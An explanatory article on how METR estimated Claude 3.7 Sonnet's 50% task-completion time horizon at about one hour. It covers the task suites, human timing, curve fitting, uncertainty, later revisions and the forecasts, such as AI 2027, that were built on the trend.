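# METR's estimate of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's task time horizon

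## How METR arrived at one hour

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do without human help. In March 2025 it introduced a measure called the task-completion time horizon. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic had released that February, had the highest time horizon in the study, which METR estimated at 59 minutes with a wide margin of error.

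Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which describes the model and its safety tests, calls it a "hybrid reasoning model". It can answer straight away or, in an "extended thinking" mode, write out a long stretch of reasoning first. The model only produces text on its own, so METR turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The 59-minute estimate therefore describes the model and its scaffold together.

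Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because they were dissatisfied with ordinary benchmark scores. Many benchmarks consist of artificial problems with little economic value. Designers often pick problems because current models fail them, which skews comparisons with people. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models soon score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. That leaves no good way to compare models from different years. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts all the models on a single scale. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a time horizon of about 2 seconds, and the time horizon of the best models since then has doubled roughly every seven months.

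In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, its announcement of the paper, METR also pointed out that models were beating experts on exam-style questions but could not reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one. If that is right, the length of a task should predict failure better than the knowledge it requires.

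### The tasks

The original suite had about 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. These were too hard to measure the oldest models (a version of GPT-3 scored zero on all of them), so METR wrote 66 very short tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take between 1 and 30 seconds. One of them is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

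In "munge_data", a task rated at 56 minutes, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. In the eight-hour task "cuda_backtesting", the agent must speed up a Python tool that tests trades against past data. It has to make the tool run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of the tool's functions.

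### Timing the humans

METR hired professionals ("baseliners") with an average of about five years' experience and had them work in the same environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than other baseliners. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees with a custom web app, because the usual setup adds seconds of overhead, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. In all, METR used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time.

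When several people finished a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. Human times vary by ratios more than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted model success better. In a later note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. In RE-Bench, however, everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR fixed the task length at eight hours and used the human scores to set a pass mark.

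METR excluded failed attempts when calculating task lengths, though people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. It did so partly because working out how the human success rate on each task rises with time would have taken many more attempts. METR also thought that many of the failures had little to do with the tasks. Some people lacked the particular expertise, and others seemed to have become bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme added to the problem, because a contractor facing a hard task could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to the next one.

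Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in an hour, and the other two give up after three hours. METR records a length of one hour, although a typical member of the group would need longer. Understating task lengths in this way lowers a model's estimated time horizon. Kwa and colleagues expected the effect to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

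Baseliners' lack of background knowledge creates a bias in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and found that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue, which called for simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models, all older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, never completed it in about 30 runs. METR designed the tasks in its suite to need far less background. Even so, it warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page for its current estimates, that its task lengths probably overstate what a professional would need in their day-to-day job. The hour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is closer to an hour of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

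Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, counting their failures. It was about 1.5 hours, though people paid for up to eight hours per task ought to have a horizon of around eight hours. They considered the figure artificially low because the guessing and early quitting that METR had kept out of the task lengths counted here as ordinary failure. A direct comparison, which would make Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly two-thirds as capable as a skilled professional, would therefore underrate the professional.

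### Running and scoring the agents

METR ran each agent about eight times on each task. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

METR then scored every run as a pass or a fail. Where a task gave partial credit, METR set the pass mark at a human level. For HCAST this was the target score the baseliners had aimed for, and for RE-Bench it was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues counted partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the model's ability, because on most tasks, averaging half marks is easier than matching a human half the time.

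METR's last adjustment was for near-duplicate tasks. Many tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. METR therefore weighted each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### From pass rates to 59 minutes

METR then fitted a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

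p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the task's length in human time. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chose the h and β that best matched the agent's passes and failures, after weighting. Because the formula uses logarithms, the change in the odds of success depends only on the ratio between task lengths, so going from half an hour to an hour lowers the odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

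The formula is easier to work with as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes. METR also published an 80% time horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 80%, which was about 15 minutes for this model. These two horizons determine the slope, β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (59/15)^β. Taking natural logarithms gives β = ln 4 / ln 3.93, or about 1.0. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are 59 divided by the task length in minutes.

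The percentages in this table are derived from the two published points. They are not success rates that METR observed.

| Task length (human time) | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 14.8 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.49 to 1 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.12 to 1 | 11% |

In its announcement, METR wrote that current models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks under 4 minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about 4 hours. The derived curve fits the short-task figure reasonably well, but it seems to overestimate success on long tasks, where predicted success does not fall below 10% until almost nine hours. Some of the gap may be because METR was describing current models as a group.

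The shape of the curve probably accounts for more of it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, breaks down Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates by task length. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, give or take 15 points, and on none between two and four hours. The suite had only six tasks in the longer range, and the post suggests that the failures may be related to most of them being cybersecurity contests. A smooth curve with two parameters can't follow a drop like this, so it is too low for the one- to two-hour tasks and too high for the two- to four-hour ones. According to the post, the zeros kept the estimate under an hour.

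Very easy tasks also distort the fit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted slope shallower, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one. The 15-minute figure is therefore weaker evidence about reliability than it seems. It comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 59 minutes, and METR notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at hard tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR estimates of about 55 minutes for the same model's 50% horizon and 20 minutes for its 80% horizon, which would imply a steeper slope of about 1.4 and only 12% success at four hours.

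Another reason to treat the 15 minutes with care comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, in which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models on a later, larger suite of 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so human time predicts little within that range.

### Two misreadings

The hour in a one-hour time horizon is how long a task takes a human, though people often take it to mean that the model can work on its own for an hour. METR doesn't use the agent's working time in the calculation, so an agent that finishes "munge_data" in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes forty. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look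 up.

METR predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet will fail half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, even within METR's own suite, so the estimate does not mean the model can do any task of that length. The chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models, so running an agent again after it fails will often produce another failure. When an agent attempted one task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

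The figure may not apply outside software. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Some work is also worth handing to an AI only if the success rate is much higher than 50%. METR mentions 98% or more for tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. On the curve derived above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 98% only on tasks that take a person a little over a minute or less, and Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support confident estimates even at 95%.

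## How precise the figure was and how it was revised

The published values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon all fall between 50 minutes and an hour. Kwa and colleagues gave "around 50 minutes" in the abstract of their March 2025 paper and 59 minutes in the body, and did not explain the difference. On 4 April METR published the results of a separate evaluation of the model and added the model to its online chart. Later that month a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* compared o3, a new OpenAI model with a horizon of about an hour and a half, with "Claude 3.7's 54 minutes", and did not explain the number.

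In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite and changed the software that runs the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon as 56 minutes on the original suite and 60 minutes on the new one.

| Date | Where the value appeared | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Abstract of the paper | around 50 minutes | – |
| March 2025 | Body of the paper | 59 minutes | – |
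| April 2025 | LessWrong comment | 54 minutes | – |
| January 2026 | METR, original suite | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes |
| January 2026 | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |

METR attributes the changes between suites mainly to the revised tasks and random variation between runs, and only slightly to the new software. It gives no reason for the drop from 59 to 56 minutes on the original suite.

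To check the effect of the software, METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on each suite with both Vivaria, its own platform, and Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute.

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 56 minutes (29 to 94) | 59 minutes (27 to 114) |
| New suite | 56 minutes (32 to 90) | 57 minutes (30 to 101) |

These four estimates differ by at most three minutes, and the intervals around them are far wider than any of the revisions. The 60 minutes in the first table also comes from the new suite on Inspect, and METR does not say why it differs from 57.

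### What the confidence interval covers

The confidence interval mostly reflects how much the time horizon estimate might have changed if another team had written a different set of tasks to the same brief. METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected.

The bootstrap resamples at three levels. METR draws task families at random from its list, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families turn up more than once and others not at all. Within each family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws from the agent's eight or so runs. It then recalculates the weights and refits the logistic curve, which gives a slightly different time horizon. METR repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled horizons.

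Resampling whole families of tasks matters because related tasks, and repeated runs of the same task, mostly give similar results. Eight runs on each of 170 tasks make about 1,360 results, but these contain less information than the same number of independent results would. A bootstrap that treated them as independent would produce an interval that is much too narrow.

The interval of 28 to 94 minutes therefore means that a different sample of similar tasks could plausibly have put the model at half an hour or at an hour and a half. METR notes that its bootstrap overstates the variation between runs, and the four estimates above suggest that repeating the same test would change the result by only a few minutes. In its March 2026 analysis of modelling choices, METR called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in both directions.

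Adding a third more tasks to the suite barely narrowed the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top of the interval was 3.4 times the bottom on the original suite and 3.3 times on the new one. The new tasks helped most with newer models, because METR doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more.

### Why METR trusted the slope more than the hour

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because errors in the horizon estimates are highly correlated between models. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so if METR happened to choose easier or harder ones, every model's horizon would be too high or too low. The correlation between two models' success rates across tasks averaged 0.73. It was still 0.40 after Kwa and colleagues adjusted for task length, so models tend to fail on the same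 tasks for reasons other than how long those tasks take people.

This kind of error does not affect the growth rate if it changes every model's horizon by the same factor. METR put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, at 59 minutes. That is a ratio of about 1,770, or 10.8 doublings, one every 203 days. If the tasks overstated every model's horizon by a factor of two, the true horizons would be 1 second and 29.5 minutes, but the ratio and the doubling time would be the same.

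An error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate alone would also change the slope little, because the models' time horizons range from seconds to an hour. Moving that one model to 28 minutes lengthens the two-point doubling time to about 225 days, and moving it to 94 minutes shortens it to about 191. METR's own fit through all the leading models gave 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues argued that even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still point to AI agents being able, within a decade, to do software work that takes humans days or weeks.

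In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR again called the slope, and the date it extrapolated from that slope, more important than the exact horizon of any one model. It also warned against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. This is a good defence of the growth rate because it applies even if every horizon is wrong by a factor of ten. For the same reason, it isn't evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle one-hour tasks half the time.

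METR's estimate of the growth rate held up better over six years than over two when it changed its task suite. The new suite raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 7% and GPT-5's by 55% but lowered that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, so the errors were not entirely shared across models. These uneven changes shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That is only just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, and METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

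### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but keeps the rest of the method fixed, including the scoring rule, the human times, the scaffold and the shape of the curve.

Of these, the scoring rule moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate the most. Partial credit gives a result of nearly two hours, which is outside the 28-to-94-minute interval. An agent that earned half marks on every run of a task would average 50% under partial credit, but under METR's rule it would fail every run if the pass mark were higher than that. Kwa and colleagues saw some merit in partial credit because it counts progress on the eight-hour research problems that would score zero under a pass mark. But they thought it overstates recent models' horizons and probably exaggerates the growth rate, since longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores. Their reasons for preferring pass or fail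 are sound, but whether a model succeeds "half the time" depends heavily on what METR counts as a success.

The human times are noisy as well. METR compared people who had finished the same task and estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. A single timing of a one-hour task could easily be 20 minutes or three hours. Researchers' estimates, which METR uses where it has no valid timing, are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the noise, but many tasks have few successful attempts.

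To find out how much this matters, METR added more random noise to the task lengths, refitted the curves, and measured how the horizons changed as the noise grew. It then extrapolated backwards to guess what the horizons would be without noise. The method is rough, and METR stresses that the results are uncertain. It found no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That is plausible for a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet because many tasks are shorter than its horizon and many are longer, so overestimated and underestimated lengths can roughly cancel out. But the noise consistently lowered 80% horizons, which is another reason to think that 15 minutes was too low.

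A bias that affects all the human task times does not average out as random noise may. METR thinks that different conventions for measuring these times could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Task lengths and horizons would have been longer if METR had accounted for the failed attempts it excluded, and shorter if it had timed top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies.

METR also made only a limited effort to get the best performance from each model. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of engineering time on each of two other models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes for the rest. They described their results as a reasonable lower bound. More than 80% of the successful runs cost under a tenth of what a human expert would have cost for the same task, so money was not the obstacle. A tailored scaffold or more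 computation per task might therefore have raised the estimate. The comparison of platforms is somewhat reassuring, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both, while GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. But both setups were general-purpose, so the comparison can't show what a tailored one would have achieved.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program penalized the square of the slope, a technique called regularization that statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow.

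According to METR, the penalty made the curve too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of very weak models and raise those of very strong ones. It affected models in between less. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty had lowered the 80% horizons of all models, and the correction changed those of earlier models more.

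This may be the source of the roughly 55 and 20 minutes that *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For a model in the middle of the range, removing the penalty should change the 50% horizon a little and the 80% horizon a lot.

After finding the mistake, METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For the most recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Estimates for earlier models generally changed less, and the results mostly stayed within the existing confidence intervals. The method that best predicted results on unseen tasks was simpler than METR's own and used the same slope for all the models.

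### Human minutes and AI difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of each task from the results of all 26 AI models, together with a curve that converts human time into difficulty. In simplified form, their model is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ, where θ = f(log t) + task and family effects

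Here α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and p and t are the chance of success and the human time, as before. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f curve, requiring only that it never fall. They tested the fit on task families they had held back, and it did better than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, although for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

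The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a true horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the March 2025 paper, the models leading up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons in the flat stretch, with Claude 3 Opus at about 6 minutes, GPT-4o at 9, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18 and 29. If tasks of all these lengths are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could move a model across most of that range.

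Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of each model's ability, α, and the two matched almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale). Because METR fits a straight line through results on the whole suite, its horizons rise steadily with ability even where the true relationship is flat. A doubling on METR's chart therefore represents a similar gain in ability wherever it occurs, so the chart did not exaggerate the progress. The horizons' values in minutes are less reliable. For models that METR put between 2 and 15 minutes, the new fit changed the horizons substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals.

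Nguyen and Fithian do not give a horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their estimate is probably not far from an hour. Their horizons differ from METR's mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, and METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above that range. For the strongest models, the different fits nearly coincide.

They do not establish why the curve goes flat, but METR's recordings of its baseliners suggest one possible cause. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If an easy task and a somewhat harder one both begin with several minutes of reading, the human times are a poor guide to which is more difficult. That overhead matters much less in a task that takes an hour.

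## What was projected from the figure in 2025

METR's chart shows the 50% time horizon of each leading model against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a horizon that keeps doubling at a steady pace forms a straight line. In the March 2025 paper, METR fitted such a line to 11 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

log(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

The slope, b, corresponds to a doubling time of 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), or growth of about 3.3 times a year. The line fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, whereas linear growth in minutes and a hyperbola fitted badly. METR also considered curves with more parameters, such as one with a shrinking doubling time, but thought they would probably fit noise with only 11 data points.

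METR's earlier attempts at a trend had been much less stable. It first used nine models from 2023 and 2024 and only the longer tasks. The doubling time was about six months for all nine models but about three for the 2024 models alone, and METR did not think it could forecast from such data. Adding the very short SWAA tasks let it extend the trend back to 2019. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet included, the newer models' horizons on the longer tasks doubled every 191 days. A line fitted to those horizons and extended backwards roughly matched the older models, which is a fair test because the older models were not used to fit the line.

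Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 both lay above the long-run trend line, so any projected date depends on whether the projection starts from the line or from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. Starting from 59 minutes assumes that later models will keep the lead over the trend, while starting from the line treats that lead as noise that will disappear.

### A possible speed-up

Using only models released in 2024, METR found a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure. It was much less confident in this recent trend. Even with the early 2025 models added, the fit used only six models, and the gap between them and the long-run line was hard to tell from noise. The gap remained when METR changed its method, for example by counting partial credit. METR left testing whether the slope had really changed to later work.

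METR suggested that growth had sped up because companies changed how they train models. Companies had begun to let models attempt whole tasks and to reward them for the outcome, which teaches models to carry out many steps in sequence. Growth could stay fast if companies kept scaling this up, or slow again once they had used up the easy gains. METR thought faster growth was more likely.

METR also expected two other factors to affect the trend later. The computing power used to train leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and it was unclear whether companies could manage many more such increases within five years. However, METR thought AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up the trend again. The faster pace did continue for a while. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*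 puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months.

### From an hour to a month

METR projected the trend to a horizon of one month, which it counted as 167 working hours. New employees finish learning the basics of their job and start doing valuable work after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to acquire the background knowledge that METR's short, self-contained tasks leave out. METR also cited an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month would be able to write large applications and make scientific discoveries.

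The wait for a one-month horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

wait = D × log₂(10,020/h)

Here D is the doubling time, h is the starting horizon in minutes, and 10,020 is the number of minutes in 167 hours. From 59 minutes, the horizon has to grow about 170-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. The table counts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in late February 2025.

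| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes | 212 days | 4.3 years | June 2029 |
| 59 minutes | 104 days | 2.1 years | April 2027 |
| 29.5 minutes | 212 days | 4.9 years | January 2030 |
| 5.9 minutes | 212 days | 6.2 years | May 2031 |
| 59 minutes | 424 days | 8.6 years | autumn 2033 |

METR's central estimate was late 2029, several months later than the date in the first row. Starting from the trend line instead of from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's position above it would account for roughly that difference. The size of the difference suggests that the line was between 30 and 40 minutes when the model came out.

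The table also shows that the projected date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting value. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, or seven months, to the wait, and cutting it to a tenth adds just under two years. But doubling the doubling time doubles the wait, adding 4.3 years. Moving from one end of the wide confidence interval around the 59 minutes to the other shifts the date by only about a year, whereas using the recent trend instead of the long-run one brings it forward by more than two years.

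METR gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031. To get it, METR perturbed its data 10,000 times, varying the tasks, runs, models, human times and fitting choices, and projected the trend each time. On the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. These ranges are narrow because they assume that the past trend continues and that it applies to real work. METR said most of its uncertainty came from those two assumptions, so the 80% interval is not a forecast of when such an AI will exist.

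An AI that fails half its month-long tasks would not be a dependable employee. In *METR*, a forum thread announcing the paper, West (2025) estimated that requiring 80% success would delay the projected date by about two doublings, or a year. A commenter objected that this assumes the trend will continue. If the 50% horizon stopped growing, the 80% horizon would remain much shorter, perhaps too short to matter. West agreed that this was possible but guessed that when the trend broke, growth would speed up.

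### How AI 2027 used the horizon

The best-known use of METR's results in spring 2025 was in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027. In the thread under West's post, a reader shared a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calling the trend "probably the most important single piece of evidence" on when human-level AI would arrive. The scenario was mostly written before METR's paper appeared, so its dates did not originally come from the paper.

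*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project about its methods, noted that METR's one-month milestone would arrive in 2030 on the long-run trend and in 2027 on the recent one. The group's own *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had a more demanding target. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

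The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extended METR's trend. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, not the 59 minutes, and treated the 15 minutes as exact. After considering METR's various trends, they chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They gave a 40–45% probability that growth would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

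They disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought real projects were much harder than METR's tasks and the best engineers much faster than its baseliners. If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it takes 10% less, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

The next table applies this to their median values. It leaves out their other adjustments, such as those for AI speeding up AI research and for the time needed to make the system fast and cheap.

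| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland's disagreement changes the projected date by more than two years if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, but by only eight months if the doublings speed up. In the full simulation, this method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for other methods and outside events, had medians of 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

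The main objection was to the accelerating curve. Its formula gives at most 10T, or 45 months, for any number of doublings, so the horizon becomes infinite by about the end of 2028. This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out that a model starting at 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one starting at 15 minutes, and argued that the forecasters had given far too much weight to a curve with so little support.

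The forecasters replied in December 2025, in AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that how fast the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later. They also defended the idea that doublings get faster, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach. They added that long projects draw on the same few skills, such as planning and catching mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

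This answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. The forecasters considered METR's data weak evidence of acceleration and relied mostly on the conceptual arguments. Lifland also estimated how much harder projects of different lengths were, without checking what his answers implied for the model. They suggested that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. On those guesses, 10% was too aggressive for the range just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

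They also conceded a programming error that had brought the date forward by nine months. Correcting all the problems that titotal and another critic had raised, along with a few they had found themselves, moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. (In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again expected AI that surpasses human AI researchers in 2027, but mainly because of a separate METR estimate of how fast research was moving at Anthropic.)

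### Whether the trend carries over to real work

All these dates are for tasks like METR's, which a program can score and in which a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. To see how much that mattered, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". A task scored a point, for example, if it came from real life, if its circumstances changed while the agent worked, or if it involved a limited resource the agent could waste.

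Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8% after allowing for task length. But progress over time was similar on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves had risen by about 40 percentage points since the start of 2023. In their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic interpreted the difference in success between the halves as a delay, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only reached the level on messier tasks under an hour that a version of GPT-4 had passed on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier.

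A fixed delay would postpone METR's dates without changing the growth rate. But the suite contained few very messy tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, METR found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on its own tasks for models of the same period. METR suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's human times, which were annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues rated at under 15 minutes. For two issues rated at one to four hours, the estimates were about right.

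Underestimating how long only the easy issues take makes weak models look weaker than they are, which steepens the trend. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. The comparison therefore supports exponential growth on a second set of tasks, but not the 70-day doubling time.

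Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the issues from METR's own code. The AI models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times reasonably well and the maintainers' times badly, though with so few issues the comparison could only have detected a large mismatch. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 69 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right every time. None of the models scored at all on three other issues.

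Horizons might be shorter by the same factor if measured in maintainers' time, which would delay the projected dates by 1.3 to 2.4 years at the long-run rate. The correction is probably smaller for month-long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the code while working.

### Working code and usable code

In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on other people's working codebases, which none of the experiments above did. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running the model attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had originally spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's work with tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent could not see these tests.

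The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. That is close to the 43% that the curve derived earlier, with its 59-minute horizon, gives for a 1.3-hour task. The result is arguably better than expected, because the task times were maintainers' times and contractors might have needed much longer. However, METR had picked issues with good tests, and those issues may also have been unusually well defined.

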